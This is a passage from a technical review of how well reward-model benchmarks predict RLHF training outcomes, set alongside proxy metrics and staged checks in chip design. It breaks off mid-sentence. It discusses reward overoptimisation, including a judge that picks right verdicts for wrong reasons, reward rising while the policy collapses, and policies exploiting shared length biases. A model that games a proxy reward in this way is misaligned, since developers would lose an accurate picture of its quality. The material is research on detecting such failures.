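*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training a policy on a reward model. The benchmark uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a prompt, read responses from two anonymous language models and choose the better one. The benchmark contains 16,038 votes from 6,120 people on the responses of 20 models. A reward model's accuracy is the share of votes in which it scores the chosen response higher, not counting votes for a tie.

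Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that eight earlier open reward models matched between 59.2% and 64.2% of these votes. Their own 8-billion-parameter model matched 77.3%, and an experimental version trained on more data matched 79.8%.

The earlier models had done much better on RewardBench, the first widely used reward model benchmark. One of them, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, scores 95.1% there and 64.2% on the human votes. GPT-4o, a general language model used as a judge, scores lower on RewardBench (86.7%) but higher on the human votes (67.7%). A high RewardBench score is therefore weak evidence that a reward model matches human judgment.

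Accuracy on pairs is the same measure as pairwise agreement in the chip studies, so it converts to Kendall's tau in the same way. For example, an accuracy of 75% corresponds to a tau of 0.5.

| Proxy and ground truth | Pairwise agreement | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| Google's proxy cost and worst negative slack, 30 layouts | 52.6% | 0.05 |
| Earlier open reward models and human votes | 59–64% | 0.18–0.28 |
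| Google's proxy cost and routed wirelength, 30 layouts | 70.1% | 0.40 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters, and human votes | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| OpenROAD's wirelength estimate and routed wirelength, 20 circuits | 91.7% | 0.83 |

The table doesn't establish that the best reward model is a better predictor than Google's proxy cost, even though its tau is well above the proxy's, because converting overall accuracy to tau can hide poor performance on hard pairs. Some of the Arena pairs are easy, because the 20 models range from small open ones to GPT-4o. Suppose half the pairs are easy and a reward model gets 95% of them right, but only 55% of the hard ones. Its overall accuracy is 75%, which converts to a tau of 0.5, but its tau is only 0.1 on the hard pairs, where a developer most needs help.

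Leaving out ties also raises the figure. If people judged 20% of pairs to be ties and the reward model got 75% of the others right, 60% of all pairs would be concordant and 20% discordant. Tau would be 0.4 with ties counted in the total, as in the basic formula, and 0.5 with ties left out.

The 30 chip layouts are all of one circuit and from one placer, and tau is computed over every pair of them. An Arena vote compares two responses to one prompt, usually from different models. High average agreement with thousands of these votes doesn't show that the reward model could rank 30 responses by one policy to the same prompt. Each vote is also one person's opinion, and another person might have voted the other way.

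### Best-of-n selection

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a reward model's benchmark score predicts its best-of-n results. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains, including factuality, mathematics and safety. In five of the domains, the reward model scores four responses, one of them correct, and gets credit only if it scores the correct one highest. The researchers then had Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, write 16 responses to each prompt from seven other test sets, and each of 113 reward models selected one response per prompt. The Pearson correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and its average result on the seven test sets was 0.87.

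A reward model that scores 75% in the four-response format ranks all three wrong responses below the correct one on 75% of prompts, and between none and two of them below it on the rest. Its pairwise accuracy is therefore between 75% and 92%, so the score does not correspond to a tau of 0.5. In practice, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 79.5% on the original benchmark but 90.1% in *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which split the prompts into pairs and left out one domain.

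The correlation of 0.87 is good evidence for using the benchmark to choose a reward model for best-of-n, with some reservations. The 113 reward models cover a wide range of quality, which raises the correlation, as including terrible layouts does in a chip study. Many are variants that Malik and colleagues trained from a handful of base models, so there are fewer than 113 independent cases. Most of the seven test sets have answers that a program can check, so the result is mainly about finding correct responses and less about finding the ones people like.

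A single accuracy figure can also miss failures that appear only with many candidates. Frick and colleagues sampled 32 responses per prompt from the same language model and plotted the quality of the response each reward model selected against the number of candidates. On programming problems, many reward models selected worse responses as the number of candidates grew.

### Training a policy

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, compared best-of-n and training directly. They built ten reward models by reversing different shares of the labels in the training data, then let each in turn play the part of the ground truth for the other nine. That gave 90 combinations of proxy and ground truth. For each, they optimised a policy on the proxy and another on the ground truth, and calculated how much of the possible gain the proxy delivered:

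share of gain = (proxy-trained policy − starting policy) / (ground-truth-trained policy − starting policy)

All three policies are scored by the ground truth. If the starting policy scores 2.0, the one optimised on the ground truth 3.0 and the one optimised on the proxy 2.6, the share is 0.6. Kendall's tau between the proxy's accuracy and this share was 0.66 for best-of-n and 0.47 for PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Even this experiment was a fairly easy test, because the ten reward models differed mainly in how much random error their training labels contained. Commercial and academic reward models also differ in their data, base models and training methods, so their errors are probably more varied.

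Malik and colleagues used more realistic reward models. They trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO against 17 of them in separate runs and averaged each policy's scores over nine test sets. The starting policy averaged 54.1. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced policies about as good as an existing model that averaged 60.3. Its developers had trained it on the same kind of preference data without a separate reward model. The benchmark was useful for identifying poor reward models but not for telling decent ones from good ones.

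Some reward models with top benchmark scores did much worse than that. The largest drop came when the reward model and the policy started from different versions of a language model. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct often failed to improve the Tulu policy, although Llama Instruct and Tulu come from the same base model. Results also fell when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used to train the policy. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to their own base model rather than use the published reward model as it is.

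A mismatch between tools weakened DREAMPlace's wirelength estimate in a similar way. The cause was clear in that case, but nobody has shown why lineage matters so much for reward models. The reward-model evidence also comes from a single starting policy, although Malik and colleagues repeated the mismatched runs with a weaker penalty for drift and got the same drop.

Frick and colleagues ran one of the few studies in which people judged the trained policies. They trained a language model with several reward models and put the resulting policies on Chatbot Arena. A reward model's accuracy on human votes was the best predictor of how people rated its policy. Among the top reward models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings. Lai and colleagues note as a limitation that the training method used a fixed set of responses. The reward models therefore never had to score the new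 kinds of response that a policy writes as it changes.

### Reward variance and harmless errors

Accuracy and best-of-n depend only on which response scores higher, but training also depends on the size of the difference. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model can slow training badly if its scores vary too little across the policy's own responses.

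Two responses are enough to see the effect. Suppose the policy writes A with probability p and B otherwise, and the reward model scores A higher by d. Training adjusts a number z inside the policy, where p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Then

slope of average reward with respect to z = p(1 − p) × d

variance of reward = p(1 − p) × d²

With p = 0.5 and d = 2, the slope is 0.5 and the variance is 1. With d = 0.02, the slope is 0.005 and the variance is 0.0001. If A is better, both reward models are 100% accurate and best-of-n selects A with either, but the policy initially learns a hundred times more slowly from the model with d = 0.02.

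A developer can multiply all the scores by a constant, or use a training algorithm such as GRPO, which divides each score by the spread of scores for the same prompt. Either method fixes a reward model whose scores are uniformly compressed. Rescaling doesn't help as much when the reward model separates benchmark responses widely but barely distinguishes the responses written by the policy being trained, because it enlarges the errors along with the real differences. The same reward model can therefore train one policy well and another poorly, and no fixed set of pairs can reveal this.

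Some errors also matter more than others. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses which responses gain probability during training. In the simplest case, a response's probability grows at a rate proportional to its current value times how far the response's score exceeds the policy's average. A response that scores below average generally loses probability, so a somewhat wrong score for it usually does little harm.

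More surprisingly, some errors help training. In one of their simulations, the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre response 0.8 and all others −1. If the mediocre response is much more likely at the start, it gains probability first, and the policy can get stuck on it for a very long time. With a reward model that wrongly scores the mediocre response −1, the policy moves straight to the best response. This reward model scores the best response correctly, but its error on the mediocre one would lower its score on an accuracy test.

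Shang and colleagues used the analysis to define harm-aware accuracy. Suppose the policy's responses to a prompt score 2.0 on average, and the reward model gives the preferred response 1.2 and the rejected one 1.5. Ordinary accuracy counts this as a mistake, but harm-aware accuracy does not, because the rejected response scores below average and is unlikely to gain probability.

They trained four policies with 13 reward models, running each combination three times. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gains from training better than ordinary accuracy. But in the main experiment, the Spearman correlation with those gains stayed below 0.4 for every version of accuracy and was sometimes negative. Their theory explains why accuracy can mislead, but harm-aware accuracy is still a poor basis for choosing a reward model.

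### Judges that write out their reasons

Some newer reward models are language models that read two responses and write a verdict, often after some reasoning that researchers can also check. Lai and colleagues compared two such judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, which were almost equally accurate on three benchmarks (74.7% and 74.1% on one of them). An 8-billion-parameter policy improved steadily when trained with Qwen3-14B as the judge. With RRM-32B as the judge, the reward kept rising while the policy's results on independent tests collapsed.

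RRM-32B often reached the right verdict for a bad reason. In an example from Lai and colleagues, someone is upset about a failed presentation, and a judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but only because it contains a bulleted list. A policy trained on that judge would learn to write lists, so they had Gemini 3 Pro write reference reasons for each verdict and checked whether a judge's reasons matched. The fidelity score is the share of pairs on which both the verdict and the reasons are right.

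Across the judges used for training, accuracy had a Pearson correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the trained policies' average results, depending on the benchmark. The fidelity score had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96.

That difference is less decisive than it looks, because there were only seven judges and RRM-32B was an extreme case. Without RRM-32B, the published figures give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the fidelity score. Checking the reasons still helps, but most of the apparent failure of accuracy comes from that one judge. RRM-32B was also the only judge not built on Qwen3, the policy's model family, which may have contributed to the collapse.

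In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using judges that either reasoned first or gave only a verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but the verdict-only judges produced policies with a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. Lineage can't explain this reversal, since all the judges and policies came from the Qwen3 family. In a separate experiment, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3% accuracy.

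Both the accuracies and the policy ratings depend on a larger reference judge, which also gives only verdicts and may favour policies trained by similar judges. When Raychev and colleagues had a different language model compare 80 pairs of stories, it chose the story from verdict-only training only 42 times. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best verdict-only policy opened with the same line. The experiments are good evidence that accuracy on fixed pairs can fail to identify the better judge for training, but they don't show that readers would prefer the resulting stories.

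Other researchers report benchmarks that predict training better. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) tests a reward model separately on six kinds of preference, and its scores correlate strongly with the quality of trained models. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) has higher correlations with both best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks do. Both claims come from the benchmarks' own developers, and the lineage results are a reason to repeat the tests with other policies before relying on either benchmark.

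### Comparing responses to the same prompt

The chip researchers compare layouts only within one circuit. Reward model scores should likewise be compared only between responses to the same prompt, because the Bradley-Terry formula leaves the general level of scores for each prompt undefined. Accuracy on pairs already follows this rule. Frick and colleagues also rescale the scores within each prompt before testing how well they separate correct from incorrect responses.

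Collecting more responses per prompt also helps. Wen and colleagues found that it strengthened the correlation between accuracy and policy results, even with the total number of responses or the labelling budget held constant. This rule has a mathematical argument and some experimental support.

### Sampling from the policy

Testing a reward model on the policy's own responses seems sensible because it will score those responses, and Razin and colleagues warn that accuracy on other responses may be misleading. Wen and colleagues got mixed results when they sampled test responses from the policy's starting model. The Spearman correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n and rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO, a rise within the uncertainty. The experiment may understate the benefit for real reward models, because the ones tested differed mainly in random label errors and there was little reason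 for any of them to fail specifically on this policy's responses.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, provide better support, though for a different measurement. They wanted to predict what a policy would do if its developers changed the reward model. They sampled 16 responses to each of 200 prompts from the current policy, scored them with the old and new reward models, and calculated

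predicted change in a feature = k × average over prompts of Cov(feature, new score − old score)

where Cov is the covariance among responses to the same prompt and k is a constant fitted to the runs. Suppose four responses have lengths of 100, 200, 300 and 400 words, and the new reward model changes their scores by −0.3, −0.1, +0.1 and +0.3. The covariance is +25, so the policy should start writing longer responses.

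They tested this in 54 training runs with controlled changes to the reward model, setting aside the runs for two reward models that made responses grow out of control. After 200 steps, the forecast had the right direction for all 20 changes where it was consistent across starting policies. The same method also ranked reward models by how much they would widen the gap between the reward and a stronger judge's scores. Over the first 30 steps, this ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with the observed one, although it covered only six reward models. By step 200, the observed ranking had largely reversed, and the correlation was −0.77. Three ordinary upgrades to the reward model kept their order throughout.

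Sampling from the policy is therefore well worth the modest effort for predicting the early effects of a change. The prediction can become inaccurate as the policy changes, but drawing new samples during training is the natural way to correct this. There is little evidence yet that on-policy sampling also makes ordinary accuracy a good predictor of the final result. Shang and colleagues measured accuracy on the training prompts, and it still correlated only weakly with the gains.

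### Counting prompts and reward models

The idea that developers should report uncertainty by prompt, as chip researchers can by circuit, is mostly an inference from the chip studies. On a test of correctness, for example, Frick and colleagues take five pairs from each of up to 512 sets of responses. If 2,560 such pairs were independent, an accuracy of 65% would have a 95% margin of error of about 2 points. The margin would be closer to 4 points if the reward model tended to get all five pairs from a set right or all five wrong. Wang, Zhang and colleagues do resample prompts when deciding whether a forecast's direction is reliable, but nobody seems to have tested whether resampling prompts leads developers to choose better reward models.

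More prompts can't make up for too few reward models. Each reward model contributes only one data point to a test of whether accuracy predicts training results, however many pairs it has scored. For Lai and colleagues' seven judges, the correlation is 0.37, and the usual approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.5 to 0.9, so accuracy could be a useless predictor or a very good one. Several variants of one base model also provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated reward models.

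### Testing among high-scoring responses

Wen and colleagues grouped responses by their ground-truth rank to find out which ones make the most useful test. For PPO, accuracy predicted the outcome best when the preferred response came from near the top and the rejected one from the middle. For best-of-n, pairs of middling and poor responses were most useful. They suggest that PPO pushes the policy further, so errors among the best responses matter more.

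The direct evidence for testing a reward model on high-scoring responses thus applies to PPO and comes from only one synthetic experiment. Developers who only want best-of-n may do better with a broader test. Accuracy will also usually be lower when the test includes only high-scoring responses, so a fall from 75% to 60% after switching to such a test doesn't necessarily mean that the reward model has got worse.

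Chip researchers finish the layout and measure it, a step that reward model research largely lacks. Wen, Shang, Raychev, Wang and their colleagues all used another learned model as the ground truth for the trained policy. That makes large experiments affordable, but a reward model and a learned judge can make the same mistake, such as scoring long responses too highly, and then a policy that exploits it will appear to improve. Chatbot Arena shows that having people judge trained policies is feasible. The closest equivalent to the chip designers' correlation study would be to do this for dozens of reward models and several unrelated policies, which would be expensive.

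## Choosing intermediate checks between the proxy and the final test

Finishing 30 chip layouts takes days of computing, and having people judge dozens of trained policies is expensive. Chip designers limit this work by checking candidates in stages. Every candidate gets the fastest check, the better ones go on to a slower and more accurate one, and only a few reach detailed routing and signoff. A stage is useful if it keeps the candidates that would do best in the final test. Hu and Kahng, in *The Inevitability of AI Infusion Into Design Closure and Signoff*, recommend the same approach for learned models. A fast, imperfect model picks out potential violations, and the trusted signoff tools then analyse them.

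### Fidelity at each stage

Chen and Han measured how well timing measurements at each stage of a chip flow predict the final timing. They took ten circuits with between 10 and 132 macros and made 20 layouts of each with OpenROAD's built-in macro placer, which minimises a weighted sum of terms such as area and wirelength. One layout used the default weights, 12 had a single weight set very high or very low, and seven changed several weights at once. They ran all 200 layouts through detailed routing and recorded the timing at intermediate stages. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each intermediate measurement and WNS after detailed routing, calculated separately for each circuit.

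| Measurement | Average correlation | Range across circuits | Hours per layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPWL | −0.03 | −0.21 to 0.14 | under 0.01 |
| Timing before clock tree synthesis | 0.05 | −0.14 to 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Timing after clock tree synthesis | 0.38 | −0.31 to 0.83 | 0.14 |
| Timing after global routing | 0.86 | 0.78 to 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Timing after detailed routing | 1 (the reference) | | 3.7 |

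Fidelity rises unevenly with running time. Timing analysis before the clock tree takes at least eight times as long as computing HPWL and is about as uninformative. The next two stages add only 0.06 hours each, and together they raise the average correlation from 0.05 to 0.86. Detailed routing takes another 3.5 hours to resolve the remaining uncertainty.

With 20 layouts, a correlation must be beyond about ±0.45 to be distinguishable from zero. None of the HPWL or pre-clock correlations reaches that threshold. After clock tree synthesis, five of the ten circuits do, while two have negative correlations. A designer who filtered at this stage would do well on some circuits and little better than chance on others, and wouldn't know in advance which ones.

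Global routing probably helps so much because it reveals most of the detours, and detailed routing mostly adjusts wires near the planned routes. Chen and Han did not test this explanation separately.

The study covers one placer, one open-source flow and one 45-nanometre cell library. OpenROAD did the timing analysis at every stage, including the last, so the 0.86 does not reflect any disagreement with a commercial signoff engine. Some weight settings were extreme, which may have widened the range of layout quality and raised the correlation. Chen and Han leave repeating the study with DREAMPlace's layouts to future work. A design team with different tools would need its own version of the table, which would take 740 machine-hours for 200 layouts at 3.7 hours each.

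### Which stage should supply training labels

The choice of stage also matters when designers train a model to predict final timing from a placement. Chen and Han trained a neural network on DREAMPlace layouts, using a map of the chip's cells and wiring and a graph of the connections between macros. They changed only the stage that supplied the timing labels.

| Source of the labels | Kendall's tau for WNS | Pairwise agreement |
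|---|---|---|
| Before clock tree synthesis | 0.13 | 56.5% |
| After clock tree synthesis | 0.16 | 58% |
| After global routing | 0.31 | 65.5% |
| After detailed routing | 0.34 | 67% |

Training on final labels instead of global-routing labels improved tau by 0.03, not much more than the ±0.02 spread between repeated training runs, and the final labels took 18.5 times as long to produce. Chen and Han collected 5,000 global-routing labels in about 63 hours by running 16 processes at once. Final labels for the same layouts would have taken about 48 days. In a fixed amount of time, global routing can label far more training data, which probably outweighs the small loss of accuracy. The comparison between the two kinds of label is more trustworthy than the absolute tau values, because tau was 0.58 when Chen and Han tested their finished predictor on other layouts, and they don't explain the difference.

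They then added the predicted timing to DREAMPlace's objective and refined the resulting macro positions. On five test circuits, WNS after detailed routing was on average 22% better than with OpenROAD's placer, and TNS was 51% better. Training the predictor on global-routing labels therefore improved timing after detailed routing, although optimizing harder against its predictions eventually made the true timing worse.

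In *LaMPlace*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) took their labels from an earlier stage. Their predictor estimates each quality measure by adding up contributions from pairs of macros, each based on the distance between the two. This is quick enough to recalculate for every position where the next macro could go. They trained it on 1,200 layouts of six circuits, with timing labels measured after cell placement but before the clock tree was built or the wires were routed. They acknowledge that these are not final measurements, but argue that the method still improves the finished chip. Chen and Han trained a similar macro-only formula and got a tau of 0.08 with pre-routing labels and 0.18 with global-routing labels.

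The evidence on LaMPlace's finished layouts is mixed. In Chen and Han's comparison, which uses LaMPlace's published figures for five circuits, final WNS is on average 32% worse than with OpenROAD's placer and TNS is 36% worse. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran both placers on six circuits in *Expertise Can Be Helpful for Reinforcement Learning-Based Macro Placement*, and LaMPlace had better TNS on all six but worse WNS on four. Pre-routing labels may therefore be more useful in some flows than Chen and Han's correlations suggest.

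Gao and colleagues also used pre-routing timing to improve their own placer. They tuned it with direct preference optimisation, a method from language-model training that makes preferred samples more probable and rejected ones less so. The preferences came from timing analysis after placement. Each circuit took 25 rounds of 20 evaluations, or 15 to 30 hours. On one large circuit, WNS improved by 29% and TNS by 23%. But both figures come from the same pre-routing measurement that guided the tuning, so they don't establish that the routed chip got faster.

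### Screening 100 layouts

Suppose a designer has 100 layouts of one circuit and wants the one with the best final WNS. Taking all of them through detailed routing costs 370 hours. Taking all of them as far as global routing and finishing only the best five costs

100 × 0.20 + 5 × 3.7 = 20 + 18.5 = 38.5 hours

This takes about a tenth of the run time, but the best layout may not be among the five. If scores at the two stages follow a joint normal distribution with a rank correlation of 0.86, the best layout is included about 82% of the time. Screening after clock tree synthesis instead would save six hours but lower that chance to about 24%. Screening before the clock tree would save 12 hours but lower it to about 6%, compared with 5% for picking five layouts at random.

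An intermediate check can eliminate a good layout. Suppose that after global routing, the five finalists have a WNS between −40 and −55 picoseconds, and the seventh-ranked layout has −58. Detailed routing then forces detours on the finalists' slowest paths, which lowers their WNS to between −70 and −95. The seventh layout needs no such detours and would have finished at −60. The designer chooses the finalist at −70 and never learns of the mistake, because nobody finished the seventh layout.

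Finishing a few randomly chosen rejected layouts as well would show how often this happens. Finishing five would add 18.5 hours. The finalists alone aren't enough because their filter scores fall in such a narrow range.

Extra filters can do harm. Using HPWL first to cut the 100 layouts to 50 would save 10 hours of global routing, but with a correlation near zero it would discard the best layout about half the time. The risk also grows with each filter added. If three filters each keep the best layout 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the best layout passes all three only 51% of the time. A very fast check is still worth running if it removes only layouts that can't work, such as those with overlapping macros.

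### False alarms and misses in routing

A stage can predict one final measurement well and another badly. Global routing predicted timing well in Chen and Han's study, but it predicts less reliably whether the finished layout will obey the factory's rules. According to the survey *Shift-Left Techniques in Electronic Design Automation* (2025), placement methods that aim for a clean global route usually ignore the detailed rules, so a layout can pass global routing and still be impossible to route in detail. For example, a tile may have enough room for all its wires but no legal way for a wire to reach one of its pins.

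The problem is worse in newer technologies. *Routability Optimization for Industrial Designs at Sub-14nm Process Nodes Using Machine Learning* (Chan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) reports that restrictions on reaching pins, and on splitting a metal layer's pattern between several masks, greatly weaken the link between congestion in global routing and violations after detailed routing. Chen and Han's 45-nanometre result is therefore no reassurance about rule violations at 7 nanometres.

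Kahng describes what happens after each kind of error. After a false alarm, the placement software spreads out cells that were fine where they were, and the team repeats work needlessly. After a miss, the team starts a long detailed-routing run that cannot succeed.

Chan and colleagues trained a model to predict the violations better. According to a presentation by Synopsys, a maker of chip-design software, the model had a true-positive rate of 74% and a false-positive rate of 0.2%, and acting on its predictions removed up to 76.8% of violations. Even a low false-positive rate can produce many false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose a layout has 100,000 small regions and 500 of them will have violations. At those rates, the model flags 370 of the 500 and 199 regions that are fine, so 65% of its warnings are right. If only 50 regions will have violations, it flags 37 of them and 200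 that are fine, so only 16% of its warnings are right.

Faster checks are sometimes more accurate too. In *RouteNet*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2018) used an image-recognition network to predict routing problems from a placement, without global routing. The network judged a layout's overall routability about as accurately as a global router in much less time, and was 50% more accurate at locating violations.

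Some of the remaining error may be impossible for any such predictor to remove. According to *CLDRoute* (2026), most predictors give one answer per placement, although the same placement can lead to several routing outcomes, depending on which detours and layers the router chooses. In *Placement Tomography-Based Routing Blockage Generation for DRV Hotspot Mitigation*, Kahng, Kundu and Yoon run early global routing several times on one placement to get different views of it, which is practical because early global routing now takes little compute relative to detailed routing. They use these views to decide where to block wires before detailed routing begins.

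If a chip team misses a violation before signoff, it usually loses time rather than producing a faulty chip, because signoff checks the whole design again. Hu and Kahng discuss models that use timing results from some corners to predict timing at corners that haven't been analysed. They find these models useful during design, but insist that predictions cannot replace the final run, which must pass at every corner. They also suggest starting with the signoff jobs most likely to expose a violation, so that the team finds out early if a design fails.

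### Stopping doomed runs

Designers can also filter out bad runs while a slow stage is in progress. A detailed router removes violations in repeated passes, 20 to 40 by default, and a run can take many days. *Reducing Time and Effort in IC Implementation* (Kahng, 2018) described an early method for stopping runs that were "doomed" to end with more than 200 violations, too many to fix by hand.

The method decides whether to continue or stop a run based on the current number of violations and its change since the previous pass. It learns from the logs of earlier runs which situations tend to end well, then chooses the option with the higher expected score, counting a small penalty for each further pass and a large reward for finishing with few violations. The resulting rule stops a run with a very large number of violations and continues one with a small number. It also continues a run with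 a moderately large number if that number is falling.

This rule stopped far too many runs, so Kahng tried waiting for several stop signals in a row. The table gives the results for 3,742 test runs on layouts of an embedded processor.

| Consecutive stop signals required | Good runs stopped | Doomed runs allowed to finish | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,317 | 3 | 35.3% |
| 2 | 307 | 3 | 8.3% |
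| 3 | 154 | 3 | 4.2% |

Waiting for three stop signals instead of one reduced the wrongly stopped runs by 88% without letting any additional doomed runs through, but each doomed run went two passes longer. The 4.2% error rate is hard to interpret because Kahng's error table doesn't include the number of doomed runs. If only 100 of the 3,742 runs were doomed, a rule that never stopped anything would have an error rate of 2.7%. In the 1,200 training runs, which came from artificial layouts, the method missed 99 doomed runs, so its low miss rate may not hold elsewhere.

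In *Doomed Run Prediction in Physical Design by Exploiting Sequential Flow and Graph Learning*, Lu, Nath and colleagues tried to identify bad runs before routing starts. They trained a network on five designs to predict final TNS from the design at two points in placement and one after clock tree synthesis, then tested it on two other designs. On one of these, predictions made after detailed placement had a typical error of 12.6% of the range of final TNS values, compared with 6.5% for predictions made after clock tree synthesis. Combining all three points reduced the error to 5.2%. Even the predictions made after detailed placement had a Pearson correlation of 0.88 with the final result.

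That is much higher than the 0.05 Chen and Han found at a similar stage, and the choice of runs probably explains much of the difference. Lu and colleagues created their runs by raising the target clock frequency by up to 1 GHz and varying how tightly the cells were packed. A run with an impossible clock target is easy to recognise early. Chen and Han's task was harder because their layouts of a circuit differed only in how the placer had arranged the macros. Lu and colleagues also don't test a stopping rule, so we don't know how many good runs a rule based on their model would stop.

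### Stages for language models

A language-model developer could set up a similar series of checks. The reward model would score every candidate. A stronger language model would judge the best ones, ordinary raters would compare the remaining ones, and experts with enough time to run code or check sources would examine the last few. The candidates could be responses to one prompt, but the method suits whole policies better because a developer may have only a few dozen policies or saved checkpoints to choose from.

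The chip results suggest that some of these checks may be no better than the cheaper ones before them. In Frick and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-4o matched fewer of the human votes than the much smaller reward model from Liu and colleagues. Using GPT-4o to choose among the responses that reward model scores highest would cost more and could well make the selection worse.

No one seems to have run an equivalent of Chen and Han's stage study for language models, though a developer could. A policy would write 20 responses to each of 50 prompts, and every stage, including the experts, would rank all 20. The developer could then calculate how well each stage's rankings correlate with the experts' within each prompt, and drop any stage that takes more resources than another but correlates no better. At half an hour per response, the experts would need 500 hours. That is a lot of skilled work, but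 a company that trains many policies could reuse the results, at least until its policies start writing noticeably different responses.

The chip-design method of stopping doomed runs is easy to apply to model training. A developer could run independent tests during training and stop after several bad results in a row, which might have cut short the collapse that Lai and colleagues saw. Kahng's results suggest that waiting for more than one bad result avoids many wrong stops, but the right number would depend on how noisy the tests are.

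Intermediate filters are harder to justify for language models than for chip design. Global routing keeps the cell positions and clock tree from the earlier stages and adds planned wires, so it works on a more complete version of the same layout. A human rater instead forms an opinion separate from the reward model's score, possibly about a different quality. If raters tend to prefer confident answers that experts would recognise as wrong, moving from a model judge to raters could make the check agree less with experts.

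The reward model and the judge may also share errors, such as overrating long responses. Suppose each misses 20% of flawed responses. If their errors are independent, only 4% of flawed responses pass both. If they miss the same flaws, the figure stays close to 20% and the second filter achieves almost nothing, so developers should measure the combined miss rate directly.

Errors that the earlier filters miss are also more serious for language models than for chips. Signoff covers the whole chip, but experts see only a small sample of what a policy will write, so a missed flaw may go straight to users. Developers therefore have more reason than chip designers to send experts some randomly chosen candidates without filtering them first.

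### Prediction-powered inference

A developer who wants to know how good a policy is on average, rather than which candidate is best, can combine many proxy scores with a few human labels. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a general method for this in 2023, called prediction-powered inference.

Suppose the developer wants to know how often people would prefer a new policy's response to the old one's. For each prompt, the human label y is 1 if the person prefers the new response and 0 otherwise. The proxy gives a prediction f between 0 and 1. The developer has N prompts with only a proxy score and another n prompts with both a proxy score and a human label. The estimate is

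estimate = average of f over the N prompts + average of (y − f) over the n prompts

The second term corrects for the proxy's average error. If the proxy predicts a 60% win rate on the small set and people's judgments give 53%, the correction is −7 points. If the proxy then predicts 62% on the large set, the corrected estimate is 55%.

Because the two sets are separate, the variance of the estimate is

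variance = Var(f) / N + Var(y − f) / n

Take 300 human labels and 10,000 proxy scores, with an outcome variance Var(y) of 0.25 and a residual variance Var(y − f) of 0.10. Using the human labels alone, the variance is 0.25 / 300 = 0.00083, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 5.7 percentage points. If the proxy's errors are uncorrelated with its predictions, Var(f) is 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15, and the combined estimate has a variance of

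0.15 / 10,000 + 0.10 / 300 = 0.000015 + 0.000333 = 0.000348

The margin of error falls to about 3.7 points. Human labels alone would need about 720 prompts to reach the same precision, so the proxy scores save roughly 420 labels. Almost all the remaining variance comes from the 300 labelled prompts, so scoring another 100,000 prompts with the proxy would barely help. A better proxy would help more because it would reduce the residual variance.

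The method works even if the proxy is biased, provided that the labelled prompts are a random sample from the same population as the unlabelled ones and the proxy wasn't trained on their labels. If the proxy is very bad, the residual variance can exceed the outcome variance, and the combined estimate is then worse than an estimate from the human labels alone. A later version of the method multiplies the proxy's scores by a coefficient chosen from the data, which shrinks towards zero when the proxy is uninformative.

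This makes prediction-powered inference a good way to compare a few finished policies, as long as each has its own human labels. It does not make the reward model safe to optimise against, because the correction holds for the average over a fixed distribution of prompts and responses, and training changes the responses. The correction is also a single number, and subtracting 7 points from every score does not fix any wrong rankings. A policy trained on the corrected scores would learn the same behaviour as one trained on the originals.

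## What happens when an optimiser pushes on the proxy

A correlation study covers only the candidates that researchers measured. An optimiser then searches for candidates with unusually good proxy scores, and some of those scores are good only because of errors in the proxy. In the mildest case, true quality improves by less than the proxy suggests. In worse cases it stops improving or falls, which is overoptimisation. A designer can't tell from the correlation measured beforehand which of these will happen.

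### Regression under selection

Suppose proxy scores and true quality follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, and measure both in standard deviations above their averages. Candidates with a proxy score of x then have an average true quality of r × x, so

expected true gain = r × proxy gain

Of 100 random candidates, the one ranked highest by the proxy scores about 2.5 standard deviations above average on the proxy. If the correlation between the proxy and true quality is r = 0.4, that candidate's expected true quality is only 1.0 standard deviation above average. Choosing by the ground truth would have gained about 2.5 standard deviations.

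The shortfall looks even larger in the proxy's own units. Suppose the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, with a variance of 1 for quality and 5.25 for noise. The correlation is again 0.4, and the proxy's standard deviation is 2.5, so the winner scores about 6.3 units above average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for this case:

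expected true gain = proxy gain × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

That is 6.3 × 1 / 6.25, or about 1.0. A designer who trusted the score would expect about six times the real improvement.

More search still helps under these assumptions. The top-scoring of 10,000 candidates has a proxy gain of 3.9 and a true gain of 1.5, so a weak proxy wastes effort but does no harm. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, an error that is the same for every candidate doesn't waste effort either, because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

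### How true quality can fall

Without the normal distribution, we can still split true quality into two parts:

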